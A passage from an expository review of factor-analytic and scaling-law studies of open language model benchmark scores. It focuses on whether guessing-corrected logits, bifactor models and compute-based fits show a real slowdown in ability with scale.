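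This is a serious problem for the idea that the bend shows a slowdown. Both plots use the same models' answers to the same questions. Correcting scores for guessing doesn't change what the models can do, so if they had reached some limit, it should also appear in the raw scores.

### Did the correction remove noise?

Federiakin attributes the higher reliability in Study 2b to the correction, which supposedly suppressed random noise. The published figures suggest a different explanation.

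The paper's reliability formula is (Σλ)² divided by the variance of the sum of all six benchmark scores. It therefore measures the reliability of an unweighted sum of the six logits, in which the benchmark with the widest spread counts most. In the raw data that is MATH, whose logits have a standard deviation of about 3, against 0.17 for GPQA. The final model leaves about three quarters of the variance in MATH unexplained, and this unexplained variance alone makes up a third of the variance of the total. Correcting for guessing raises the standard deviation of GPQA's logits to about 2.5, so MATH has less influence on the total and the reliability goes up.

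The factor score is a different quantity, because it gives MATH very little weight. Its reliability, calculated from the initial models' estimates, is about 0.98 for the raw data and 0.97 for the corrected data. These figures are probably too high, since they depend on the model's assumptions being true, but they show no improvement from the correction.

The correction seems to have made GPQA scores noisier. GPQA's standardised loading fell from 0.845 to 0.652. Many models score close to chance on GPQA, and the correction moves those scores close to zero, where logits magnify small differences. Federiakin gives the number of GPQA questions as 448, and on a test of that length luck typically moves a score by about 2 points. If two models have raw scores of 27% and 29%, they are therefore practically tied, but the gap between them grows from 0.10 logits on the raw scale to 0.72 on the corrected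 one.

Scores of exactly 0 are also a problem, because the logit of 0 is minus infinity. The correction gives a GPQA score of 0 to any model that does no better than chance. Federiakin doesn't say how the analysis handled these scores. If it replaced each zero with a small number, the size of that number determined how far the models that scored 0 fell below the others.

### What the logit does to low scores

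The correction could hardly have produced the bend by itself. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, it subtracts one constant and multiplies by another, except where it raises a negative result to 0. This kind of change doesn't affect factor analysis, just as switching from inches to centimetres doesn't affect the correlation between height and weight. On BBH and MuSR, the correction is more complicated because it is applied task by task, but it should still be close to linear. If Federiakin had used percentages, the two studies would have given almost the same factor scores.

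The logit makes the difference, because it isn't a straight line. Going from 5% to 10% is worth 0.75 logits, and going from 45% to 50% is worth only 0.20. Going from 90% to 95% is worth 0.75 again. The correction matters because it moves scores from the middle of this curve, where it is fairly straight, to the lower end, where it bends sharply. The published means show how far they move when converted back to percentages:

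| Benchmark | Chance score (%) | Typical raw score (%) | Typical corrected score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 29 | 47 | 21 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 29 | 18 |
| GPQA | 25 | 29 | 2 |
| MuSR | 34 | 40 | 8 |
| IFEval | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| MATH | 0 | 2 | 2 |

(These are averages of logits turned back into percentages, so they differ a little from ordinary means.)

BBH and MMLU-Pro together have about nine tenths of the weight in the factor score in both studies, so their scores largely determine the shape of the plot. In the final models, the estimated weights for MATH in the raw data and MuSR in the corrected data are slightly negative.

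The next table shows the size of the effect for a hypothetical model whose corrected scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro rise together, ten points at a time, while its other scores do not change. The gains in ability, in standard deviations, come from the estimates for the initial models and the chance scores above.

| Corrected score on both benchmarks | Gain in ability, raw data | Gain in ability, corrected data |
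|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 30% to 40% | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 40% to 50% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 60% to 70% | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 70% to 80% | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| 80% to 90% | 1.46 | 0.69 |

Each row up to 50% adds the same amount to the leaderboard average. The corresponding gain in ability falls by half in the corrected data but by only about a tenth in the raw data. A plot of ability against the average would be clearly bent for the corrected data and nearly straight for the raw data, as Federiakin found.

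The bend reverses above 50%. If the same leaderboard had tested much stronger models, with corrected scores between 50% and 90%, factor scores would have risen faster and faster compared with the average. Federiakin's reasoning would then imply that averages were hiding an acceleration, even if the models' rate of progress had not changed and the questions were just easier for them.

This explanation is an inference from the published tables. Federiakin didn't test it, and the calculation ignores the four lighter benchmarks. Those benchmarks could also bend the plots if models started gaining on them at a particular stage. But they have little weight in either study, so they should affect both plots in much the same way. The raw plot is nearly straight, which suggests they don't bend either plot much.

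An easy check would be to fit the factor model to the percentages without converting them to logits. The raw and corrected plots should then look nearly identical. If both were still bent, the cause would have to be the mix of benchmarks, as in version 1. Another option is to replace the logit with a different link, the function that connects scores to ability. The probit, the usual alternative, would be a weak test because it has almost the same shape as the logit. The complementary log-log link would be better because it treats low and high scores differently, which ought to change the shape of the bend.

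### The case for the corrected scale

There is a good argument that the corrected logits are the better measure of ability. Kearns starts from the three-parameter IRT model, in which even the weakest model has a chance c of guessing correctly:

p = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Rearranging this gives

ln((p − c)/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

The left-hand side is the logit of the guessing-corrected score. If the IRT model is right, it rises linearly with ability. The logit of the raw score doesn't, because near the guessing floor a large drop in ability hardly lowers the score.

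On this view, the claim that averages hide a slowdown is partly true, because for models with low scores, equal gains in the average correspond to smaller and smaller gains in ability. Suppose that equal additions of parameters took a model from 10% to 30% and then to 50% on both main benchmarks. Its average on those benchmarks would rise by 20 points each time, but its ability would rise by 1.16 and then by only 0.73.

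But most of the change happens among the weak models. In the table, the gain falls most between the first and second rows and has almost stopped falling by 40%. Federiakin says the slowdown shows up "particularly at higher ability levels", where the logit account predicts the least change in slope.

The argument also assumes, as Kearns acknowledges, that all the questions in a task are equally difficult. When difficulties vary, the percentage correct rises more gradually with ability, and the logit stretches low scores too much. The assumption is a tolerable simplification for the individual BBH subtasks Kearns worked with. It is harder to defend for Federiakin's logit of a single score for the whole of BBH, which combines two-option logic questions with counting problems that have 19 options.

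In Kearns's five-factor model of BBH subtask scores from 4,395 models, switching from raw percentages to corrected logits lowered the RMSEA from 0.088 to 0.062. The largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 72% to 41%, and a second factor accounted for 37% after the switch. Kearns didn't plot factor scores against averages, so these results don't test the explanation of the bend. They do suggest that the number of abilities behind the scores, as well as the spacing of models along them, depends partly on the scale.

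The same caution applies to the leftover correlations between benchmarks. Federiakin found different correlated pairs in the two studies, such as MATH and MMLU-Pro in the raw data and BBH and MuSR in the corrected data. Federiakin suggests that noise had hidden the meaningful pattern, and wonders whether the thinking of language models is inherently hard for people to interpret. That seems premature, because taking logits at a different point on the curve can change which benchmarks correlate.

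### Federiakin's different readings of the bend

Federiakin interprets the bend in three ways, which are not all consistent. In discussing version 1, the paper says that averages obscure a slowdown among the most able models. In discussing version 2, it says that corrected factor scores penalise weak models more heavily, as the three-parameter IRT model does. The conclusion says that averages may overestimate the weakest models, underestimate the strongest, or both.

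The first two may describe the same effect. If the logit pushes weak models further down, the standard deviation of the factor scores grows. Rescaling it to 1, as the analysis does, then squeezes the strong models closer together, which looks like a slowdown. A penalty for weak models is the better description, because the logit is known to have that effect.

The last description is right about the weakest models but not the strongest. When a curve rises and then flattens, both ends lie below the straight line that fits it best. The weakest and strongest models therefore have lower factor scores than their averages would suggest, so by that standard the average overestimates both groups. It would underestimate the strongest models only if the curve turned upwards at the top, and Federiakin does not report that.

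The plots against model size include an input, but they are weaker evidence than this suggests. Performance flattens as the number of parameters grows, and Federiakin finds this clearest in the corrected factor scores and "most confusing" in the leaderboard average. The logit would also produce clearer flattening in the corrected scores. If the strong models are mostly the larger ones, a scale that squeezes strong models together will make the curve against size flatten sooner. The raw factor scores show the flattening less clearly than the corrected ones, even though both come from the same models and parameter counts. So the flattening itself may be real, but its sharpness depends on the scale.

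The faulty MATH grades add some uncertainty to all of these plots. MATH counts for a sixth of the average and almost nothing in the factor score, so re-grading would mostly shift models to the right. Qwen models would move especially far, and many of the top 20 after the repair were Qwen models or derived from them. The bend might well be a little stronger in the repaired data, for a reason unrelated to scaling.

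### Which explanations the data can separate

Federiakin suggests three causes for the bend: different learning in weak and strong models, limits to scaling, and benchmarks that measure best in the middle. All three are hard to reconcile with the straight line in the raw data. The logit is consistent with that line, so it is the simplest explanation of the difference between the two studies. Each of the three causes could still be true of language models, and the leaderboard's data could test some of them better than others.

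The scores Federiakin already had could be used to test whether weak and strong models work differently, by fitting the factor model separately to the weaker and stronger halves of the leaderboard and comparing the loadings. If BBH and MMLU-Pro measured one ability in weak models and another in strong ones, a single scale would be misleading for both. The two groups' scores would have to overlap enough for a fair comparison, because correlations shrink when the models in a group are all alike.

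An IRT model can estimate how precisely the benchmarks measure each level of ability, but it requires answers to individual questions. This is feasible, since Kearns collected detailed results from Hugging Face's public files. The result for weak models seems fairly predictable. Hugging Face says that few models beat chance on MuSR and that most score close to chance on GPQA, so those benchmarks can't separate weak models reliably, however their scores are transformed.

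The leaderboard is least able to test whether scaling was reaching its limits. Most of the 1,543 models scored far below the maximum on every benchmark except perhaps IFEval, so the tests' maximum scores were not what limited them. But comparing the models by parameter count can't show whether scaling had reached a limit, because the larger models differ from the smaller ones in more than size.

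## Model size and the general factor across thousands of open models

Two other research teams have studied how ability varies with model size on the Open LLM Leaderboard, each using a different version of it. Both found a strong general factor that rises with the number of parameters. Both also wrote about diminishing returns, but they meant different things by the phrase, and neither tested whether averages hide the effect.

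### The general factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a counterpart to the general intelligence factor that psychologists find in people. In March 2024 they downloaded version 1 scores for 3,862 models, then discarded 85% of them, mostly because they were too similar to others. In the last step they removed models with the same number of parameters and similar names, which left 591. This rule was crude because it treated two names as similar if 20 single-character edits could turn one into the other, so unrelated models with short names could count as duplicates. But two larger samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave much the same results, so the exact rule probably doesn't matter much.

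Ilić and Gignac used 12 tests: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K and nine groups of MMLU questions. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 usually found in people. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but a statistical model with that structure gave impossible negative variances. The statistical model they settled on had a general factor, which explained 66% of the variance, and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

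In Ilić and Gignac's analysis, the test most closely tied to the general factor was a set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions, with a loading of 0.96. In Federiakin's analysis of the same leaderboard, it was ARC, which Ilić and Gignac left out. So what "general ability" means depends a good deal on which tests are included.

Other collections of models also have a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. Studies with a wider range of tasks have found more factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three in an early study of 29 models. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues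 (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarisation and legal questions, and kept eight. That number partly reflects their rule for when to stop adding factors, but the result suggests that leaderboards look one-dimensional partly because their tests are alike.

### Ability against parameter count

Ilić and Gignac had usable parameter counts for 577 models after excluding two outliers with 180 and 238 billion parameters. The correlation between parameter count and general ability was 0.54, and the rank correlation was 0.62. A straight-line fit on parameter count therefore explains 29% of the variance in general ability (0.54 squared).

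A cubic spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, explained about 6 percentage points more of the variance than the straight line. Only ten models had more than 80 billion parameters, so a second, smoothed trend covers only the models below that size. In that trend, ability rose sharply from 100 million to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. The knowledge and reading factor stopped rising at 15 to 20 billion.

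These are diminishing returns in the economist's sense, because each extra billion parameters goes with a smaller gain. But the horizontal axis shows the number of parameters, not its logarithm. As with compute, a steady gain from every tenfold increase in size would appear on this axis as a steep climb followed by a long, gentle slope, which roughly matches the result. The test therefore rules out a constant gain per added parameter, but not a constant gain per tenfold increase.

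A logarithmic curve would keep rising between 10 and 20 billion parameters, so it doesn't explain the pause there. The mix of models is a likely cause. The median size in the sample was 7.24 billion parameters, about the size of Mistral 7B, a strong model from late 2023. But many of the 13-billion-parameter models were derived from the older Llama models.

The tests themselves may partly explain the levelling off in knowledge and reading. On the US history questions, the median score was 79%, the mean 65% and the standard deviation 31 points. The distribution was also much flatter than a bell curve, which suggests two groups of models, one scoring near chance and the other scoring well. A factor that mainly separates two such groups would rise around the size where models start to get the questions right and then level off.

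Ilić and Gignac cite a 2022 finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Adding parameters without adding data would then bring diminishing returns. This explanation is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they didn't know how much data most of the models had trained on.

### One general factor and six specific ones

Hardy and colleagues had much richer data. They analysed nearly 88 million answers to individual questions from the 4,287 models that people had submitted to version 2 by the time it closed. They used a bifactor model, in which every answer depends on a general factor and on one factor specific to the benchmark:

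p = 1/(1 + exp(−(a₀g + aₖsₖ − b)))

Here g is the model's general ability and sₖ is its specific ability on benchmark k. The slopes a₀ and aₖ measure how strongly a question depends on each, and b reflects the question's difficulty. The factors are uncorrelated, so sₖ contains only what the questions in benchmark k share beyond what g explains.

Fitting this model to more than 20,000 questions at once wasn't feasible, so Hardy and colleagues drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark and fitted the model to those. They repeated this hundreds of times and combined the results, giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

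They compared the bifactor model with five other structures, including a single general factor and six unrelated factors. The bifactor model had the lowest average error in predicting held-out answers, but it still doesn't describe the data especially well. Its comparative fit index was about 0.8, below the usual threshold of 0.95, although the researchers argue that such thresholds suit much smaller studies. When they randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks and refitted the model, the RMSEA, a measure of misfit, rose only from 0.049 to 0.058. This suggests that after accounting for general ability, knowing which benchmark a question belongs to helps less than one might expect, and the "specific abilities" may not be very coherent skills.

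### How each factor changes with size

Hardy and colleagues then regressed all seven factors on the logarithm of the parameter count. They adjusted for the type of tuning, whether the model uses a chat template (a fixed format for conversations) and whether it is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters at a time. They also adjusted for the contributor, roughly the Hugging Face account that published the model. Each slope below is the change in a factor associated with a tenfold increase in parameters.

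| Factor | Slope | Reliability of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and the question depends on both the general factor and its specific factor with a slope of 1. A model ten times larger would have a 74% chance if it gained only in general ability. Including the specific factor barely changes this for a BBH question, to 73%, but raises it to 83% for an MMLU-Pro question. Larger models seem to have an extra advantage on MMLU-Pro's broad range of subjects, probably because they can store more facts.

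Instruction following depends much more on tuning. Using a chat template goes with a rise of 1.82 on the IFEval factor, while size does almost nothing for it. The same template goes with a fall of 1.03 on the MuSR factor, and Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may slightly harm their looser, more flexible reasoning. (They also describe a small but significant negative effect of size on MuSR, but their table gives +0.04 with a reliability of 0.07, which is no evidence of an effect in either direction.)

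### "Diminishing returns" for reasoning

Under the heading "Does Knowledge Scale and Reasoning Stagnate?", Hardy and colleagues write that increasing model size "yields diminishing returns for these complex reasoning skills", meaning those that GPQA and BBH test. Larger models do better on BBH, but the general factor accounts for nearly all of the improvement, leaving almost none for the BBH factor to explain. The result therefore doesn't show that bigger models have stopped getting better at reasoning.

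The slopes for the BBH and GPQA factors are close to zero over the whole range of model sizes. These are not diminishing returns in the economist's sense, which would require gains that start large and then shrink.

A bifactor model attributes to g anything that improves along with everything else. If reasoning helps with all six benchmarks, it will end up mostly in g, and the BBH factor will contain whatever is peculiar to BBH, such as its question format. The near-zero slope is therefore compatible with reasoning improving strongly with size. The average GPQA score was also only 30%, barely above chance, and the bifactor model does not account for guessing. Most models scored so close to the floor that a real difference in specialised scientific reasoning would have been hard to detect.

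Kearns makes a related criticism of factor models in general. A language model's parameter count affects nearly all of its scores, and people have no equivalent. A factor model that ignores size will tend to produce a factor that reflects size but is labeled an ability. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in this leaderboard's data is largely a proxy for size. If so, plotting that factor against size is somewhat circular.

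"Largely" may be too strong. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the average effect of size accounts for 26% of the variance in scores once differences in benchmark difficulty are removed, close to the 29% from Ilić and Gignac's correlation. The share of all variation linked to size rises to 40% if the effect of size can differ between benchmarks, contributors and so on, but even then models of the same size differ a lot in their scores.

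### Two reliabilities that measure different things

Hardy and colleagues report in their abstract that the effect of size has a reliability of 0.53 for observed benchmark scores and 0.97 for the general factor. Reliability here is β²/(β² + τ²), where β is the average slope and τ² is the variance of the slope. A value near 1 means that the slope varies little relative to its average, and a value of 0.5 means that its standard deviation is as large as its average.

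For observed scores, the slope could vary between benchmarks, architectures, contributors and types of tuning, and its standard deviation was 94% of its average. If slopes follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, larger models do worse in about one combination in seven. This variation is a good reason not to quote a single "scaling law" for the leaderboard.

Judging by the figure of 0.97, general ability seems to grow far more dependably. But Hardy and colleagues warn in a footnote that the two figures are "not directly exchangeable", because the first describes scores across the different parts of the leaderboard and the second describes latent abilities after the controls.

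The details weaken the comparison further. One formula in the appendix gives each contributor a separate slope, but the published code gives each only a separate starting level. The appendix also calculates τ² for the general factor from how much the slope changed between random sets of questions. So 0.97 means that a different set of questions would give nearly the same slope, not that size helps every contributor's models equally.

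The general factor also has an automatic advantage in reliability, because a single quantity can't vary between benchmarks. According to the published breakdown, 53% of the variation in the slope for observed scores involves differences between benchmarks. Leaving that part out would raise the slope's reliability from 0.53 to about 0.70, without estimating any latent ability.

### A straight line can't flatten

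None of this tests whether general ability levels off among the largest models. In all of Hardy and colleagues' equations, and in their code, size appears only as the logarithm of the parameter count multiplied by a slope. They didn't add a squared term or a spline, or fit separate slopes for small and large models, and they report no test of curvature in their appendices. If ability flattened at the top, the regression would give an average of the steeper and shallower slopes.

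The slope does imply diminishing returns per parameter, but that follows from using a logarithm, and it would be true of any positive slope.

Readers can't settle the matter by looking at the paper's graphs either. Before plotting the abilities, Hardy and colleagues converted them with the cumulative normal function, which never exceeds 1, and then used a logarithmic axis. A model one unit above the mean appears about 68% higher than an average model, but a second unit adds only another 16%. Steady growth in ability would therefore look like a slowdown on these graphs.

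They found that, without the controls, general ability was less strongly related to model size than leaderboard scores were. With the controls, the two were about equally related to size. The first result doesn't support Federiakin, because a weaker relationship across the whole range doesn't show that the relationship flattens among the largest models. The second is partly built into the method, because the regression uses each model's size to help estimate its ability, which pulls the estimates towards what size predicts.

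Federiakin's claim would be fairly easy to test with these data. One could put ability and the leaderboard average in standard deviations, then add the square of the logarithm of size to the regression for ability and to a matching regression for the average. If averages hide a slowdown, the squared term should be more negative for ability than for the average, though part of any difference could come from the shape of the IRT curve.

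### Changes at the top of the ranking

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by general ability and compared that ranking with the leaderboard's. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.86. Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models keep their order, was 0.66, meaning that about 83% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings and 17% were reversed.

The ranking changed most at the top, where only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1% by general ability. At the bottom, 64% of the lowest 1% stayed there. About 90% of models remained in the top tenth, though the wording is unclear on whether that means 90% of the original top tenth or of the original top 1%. Either way, most strong models did not fall very far.

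Hardy and colleagues conclude that the highest positions are very sensitive to noise. Some reshuffling is expected because models near the top often have similar scores, so a tiny change can move them many places. Specialised tuning can also raise the leaderboard average. IFEval makes up a sixth of that average, so a developer can improve a model's rank by training it to follow instructions precisely, and the bifactor model assigns much of that gain to the IFEval factor.

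But the new ranking's ability estimates come from the regression, so they depend on a model's size, tuning and contributor as well as its answers. Two models with identical answers could get different estimates because one was larger. Averaging over hundreds of sets of questions reduces random error but doesn't remove this effect. Using a model's background in this way may make the estimates more accurate on average, but it seems unfair in a competition. The near-complete turnover shows that the top 1% depends heavily on the scoring method. It's unclear which method picks the better models, because the researchers didn't check either ranking against an outside measure of ability.

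### Thousands of entries, far fewer independent cases

Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned copies of a few base models, merges of several models or compressed versions. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication, and it makes estimates look more precise than they are. If the 4,281 models in their regression were split evenly among 100 families, with a correlation of 0.8 between members of the same family, the standard formula for clustered samples implies that they would provide about as much information as 124 independent models.

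Ilić and Gignac dealt with the problem by deleting models, while Hardy and colleagues adjusted for the contributor. The adjustment helps when one person uploads 30 variants of the same model, but it doesn't help much when 30 people each fine-tune the same base model, because they count as 30 contributors and the ability regression has no term for the base model.

A model's age causes a different problem. Newer small models often beat older large ones, as Halu-8B beat airochronos-33B on version 1. That alone can bend a curve. In this invented example, both families gain exactly one unit of ability with every tenfold increase in size, but the newer family has no very large model yet:

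| Parameters (billions) | Older family | Newer family | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2 | – | 2.0 |

The average rises by 1.0 and then by 0.5, so a curve fitted to all the models would show a slowdown that neither family has. The bias can also go the other way. If only the richest laboratories build very large models, and they also have the best data, gains from better data will look like gains from size. Neither study adjusted for release date or the amount of training data when it related ability to size.

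Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. If they shelve disappointing large models, returns to size would look better than they were. Closed frontier models are missing too, and this kind of analysis needs their parameter counts as well as their scores. Maimon and colleagues tested closed models alongside open ones, but the developers of the closed models had mostly kept their sizes secret.

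## Training compute and latent ability

Parameter count ignores how much text a model has learned from, but training compute takes it into account. A common estimate of it is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected these figures for dozens of open models, including the following seven.

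| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (10²¹ operations) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7 | 0.18 | 7 | 24.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 | 0.30 | 12 | 26.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 40 | 35.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.0 | 2.0 | 84 | 43.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.0 | 4.0 | 168 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.0 | 15.0 | 720 | 66.5 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 0.37 | 387 | 30.9 |

The first six models are about the same size, but their training compute varies a hundredfold and their MMLU scores range from chance level to 66%. Four of them score higher than BLOOM, which has more than 20 times as many parameters as any of the six.

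Compute doesn't fully explain scores either. BLOOM used more than twice as much compute as Qwen1.5-7B and got half the score, presumably because Qwen's developers had better data and two more years of research to draw on. Comparisons are therefore fairer within a family, a set of models that one developer trained at several sizes with much the same recipe. This removes most of the differences in age and data that made the leaderboard-wide comparisons with model size hard to interpret.

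### A straight line in log compute, and a break in it

Suppose a model family gains one unit of ability with every tenfold increase in compute, starting from ability 0 at 1 unit of compute. Raising ability from 8 to 9 takes an additional 900 million units of compute, bringing the total from 100 million to 1 billion. Raising it from 9 to 10 takes another 9 billion. Each unit of ability takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before.

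Any straight line in log compute has these diminishing returns, so they don't indicate a problem. In a real break from the trend, each tenfold increase in compute yields a smaller gain than the last.

| Compute | Ability, straight line | Ability, with a break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2.9 |

On the straight line, a model reaches an ability of 3 with 1,000 units of compute. After the break, it needs about 21,500 units, if each tenfold increase in compute continues to add 0.3 to ability.

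Claims that scaling is approaching its limits need evidence that the trend in ability against log compute bends. Detecting a bend requires several models spread over a wide range of compute and a statistical test that allows for curvature, for example by adding the square of log compute to the regression. The bend must also not be an artefact of the ability scale.

### Observational scaling laws

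Researchers usually study scaling by training a series of models themselves, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used 77 existing models from 21 families. All were base models, which have not been tuned to follow instructions. They compared the models on eight benchmarks, six of them from version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

Ruan and colleagues summarised the scores with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. They interpret the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

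Within each family, they propose, every component follows a straight line:

capability = ν + κ log C

Here ν is the family's starting level and κ is its gain per unit of log compute. For the first component, the line explained more than 90% of the variance (R² > 0.9) within each plotted family. The line generally fit the second and third components too, but less closely.

The first component is similar to a leaderboard average, because the analysis used raw scores rather than logits and all the benchmarks contribute to the component. If anything, the straight line suggests that a suitable average can rise steadily with log compute, not that ability behaves differently from an average. Including both easy and hard benchmarks helps, because HellaSwag and WinoGrande distinguish between weak models while MMLU and GSM8K distinguish between stronger ones.

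An R² above 0.9 is also weak evidence against a break. The next table is calculated from the scores that Ruan and colleagues published, using the unweighted average of seven benchmarks (all except GSM8K). It splits each model family at the model nearest the middle of the family's log-compute range.

| Family | Models | Gain per tenfold increase, lower part (points) | Gain per tenfold increase, upper part (points) | R² of a straight line |
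|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 7 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 0.98 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7 | 15.9 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA | 4 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 0.97 |

A straight line fits all three families very well, even though the gain nearly doubles in Pythia and falls by two fifths in LLaMA. Pythia's acceleration is probably a floor effect, since its smallest models score close to chance on most of the benchmarks. LLaMA's slowdown is harder to dismiss because it also appears on MMLU alone, where the two largest models score about 60% and have plenty of room to improve. But the family has only four models, and including GSM8K might straighten the line, because large models tend to gain a lot on it.

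The study used 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B to predict how 30 larger ones would do on tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words. Its predictions were much better than those from compute alone. The researchers also published their formulas before testing them, with reasonable success, on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

However, these tests don't show that the line continues at larger scales. The method predicts a large model's score on a new task from that same model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so it would work just as well if extra compute had stopped improving those scores. When Ruan and colleagues did extrapolate from compute within a single family, using Qwen1.5 and OPT, the predictions in each family were accurate on one task and poor on another.

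The study could therefore detect the ordinary diminishing returns of a log-linear trend, and it did. It could also have revealed a severe break in the trend within a model family, but probably not a moderate one, because most families had few models and the researchers fitted only straight lines.

### Different skills, different inputs

Later work kept the idea of a few abilities behind many scores but questioned whether total compute is the right input. Doubling the parameters and doubling the tokens both double the compute, and they need not have the same effect. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, therefore used

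skill = α + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N)(log D)

Each family has its own starting level α for each skill, but all families share the β's, so Sloth can predict a large model's scores after only one smaller model in its family has been tested. On 12 benchmarks from both versions of the leaderboard, these predictions often had smaller errors than those from formulas based on total compute.

The version with three skills gave the clearest results. Reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters, while knowledge depended heavily on both parameters and tokens. Instruction following also rose with both, but tuning affected it much more. A developer who uses the same compute to train a smaller model on more text may therefore get a model with more knowledge but weaker reasoning.

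The last term in the formula can also represent a break. If a developer increases parameters and tokens in the same proportion, (log N)(log D) grows with the square of log compute. A negative coefficient β₃ would then mean shrinking gains per tenfold increase in compute, and a positive one growing gains. Maia Polo and colleagues included the term because the effect of model size may depend on the amount of data, and they didn't use it to look for a slowdown.

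For instruction following, β₃ seems to be positive. The paper calculates the best ratio of parameters to tokens for each compute budget, and two of the medium-sized budgets have the same best ratio, which lies inside the permitted range. Under the paper's formula, that can happen only if β₃ is above zero. This is an inference from the paper's table, and it is weak evidence about capability in general, because the instruction-following skill no longer had a clear meaning when four skills were fitted instead of three.

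*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used the same three inputs for 285 models and added a proper account of statistical uncertainty. A criterion that balances fit against complexity favoured about four skills over one, so a single scaling law for "ability" hides real differences between skills. But the models are divided into 170 families, partly because a tuned model is counted as a different family from its base model. Families therefore average fewer than two models each, and a family with one model gives no information about how its members improve with scale. Sharing slopes across families makes the estimates possible, but it also hides lower returns in any recent family by averaging them with the others. Like Sloth, the formula could represent a break if parameters and tokens grew together, but not one confined to the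 newest or largest families.

### The structured capabilities model

Kearns argues that factor analysis and observational scaling laws each go wrong by leaving something out. Factor analysis leaves out model size and so tends to mistake it for an ability. Principal component analysis has no error term, so the quirks of a benchmark, such as confusing instructions, end up in the estimates of capability. The structured capabilities model combines the two approaches:

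capability = w log N + remainder

transformed score = Σ(loading × capability) + error

The transformed score is the guessing-corrected logit, and the sum runs over five capabilities. The remainder accounts for differences in ability between models of the same size, and the error accounts for differences on a particular benchmark between equally able models. The input is the number of parameters, so this tests scaling with size, not compute.

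Kearns fitted the model to 19 BBH subtasks from version 2 of the leaderboard. Adding size improved the balance between fit and complexity, although the absolute fit became slightly worse. The dominant general factor had already disappeared with the switch to corrected logits, and adding size left the factors' shares of the variance almost unchanged. The results therefore don't support Kearns's claim that including size showed the dominant factor to be illusory.

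In a demanding out-of-sample test, Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of results on the omitted subtask to predict the strongest 20%. The errors below are mean squared errors on the transformed scale.

| Method | Average error | Average error without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.894 |
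| Principal components | 1.473 | 0.994 |
| Model size only | 3.561 | 2.354 |

Both estimates of capability predict the subtasks much better than model size does, so models clearly differ in ways that size doesn't capture. The structured model's advantage over principal components is much less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but most of its average advantage comes from one subtask, in which models work out when someone could have visited a place. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637, which is far from significant. A paired test, which is more suitable because both methods predict the same subtasks, gives about 0.18. The comparison also changes both the method and the data, since the principal components came from raw scores and the structured capabilities from transformed ones.

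The statistical model gives log N a constant slope, so it can detect a log-linear trend with size but has no term for a break. Kearns then drew S-shaped curves through the estimated capabilities. The third capability, which involves keeping track of several steps, rose mostly among the largest models, which is the opposite of a slowdown. But an S-shaped curve must eventually flatten, and Kearns didn't test it against a straight line.

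### Item Response Scaling Laws

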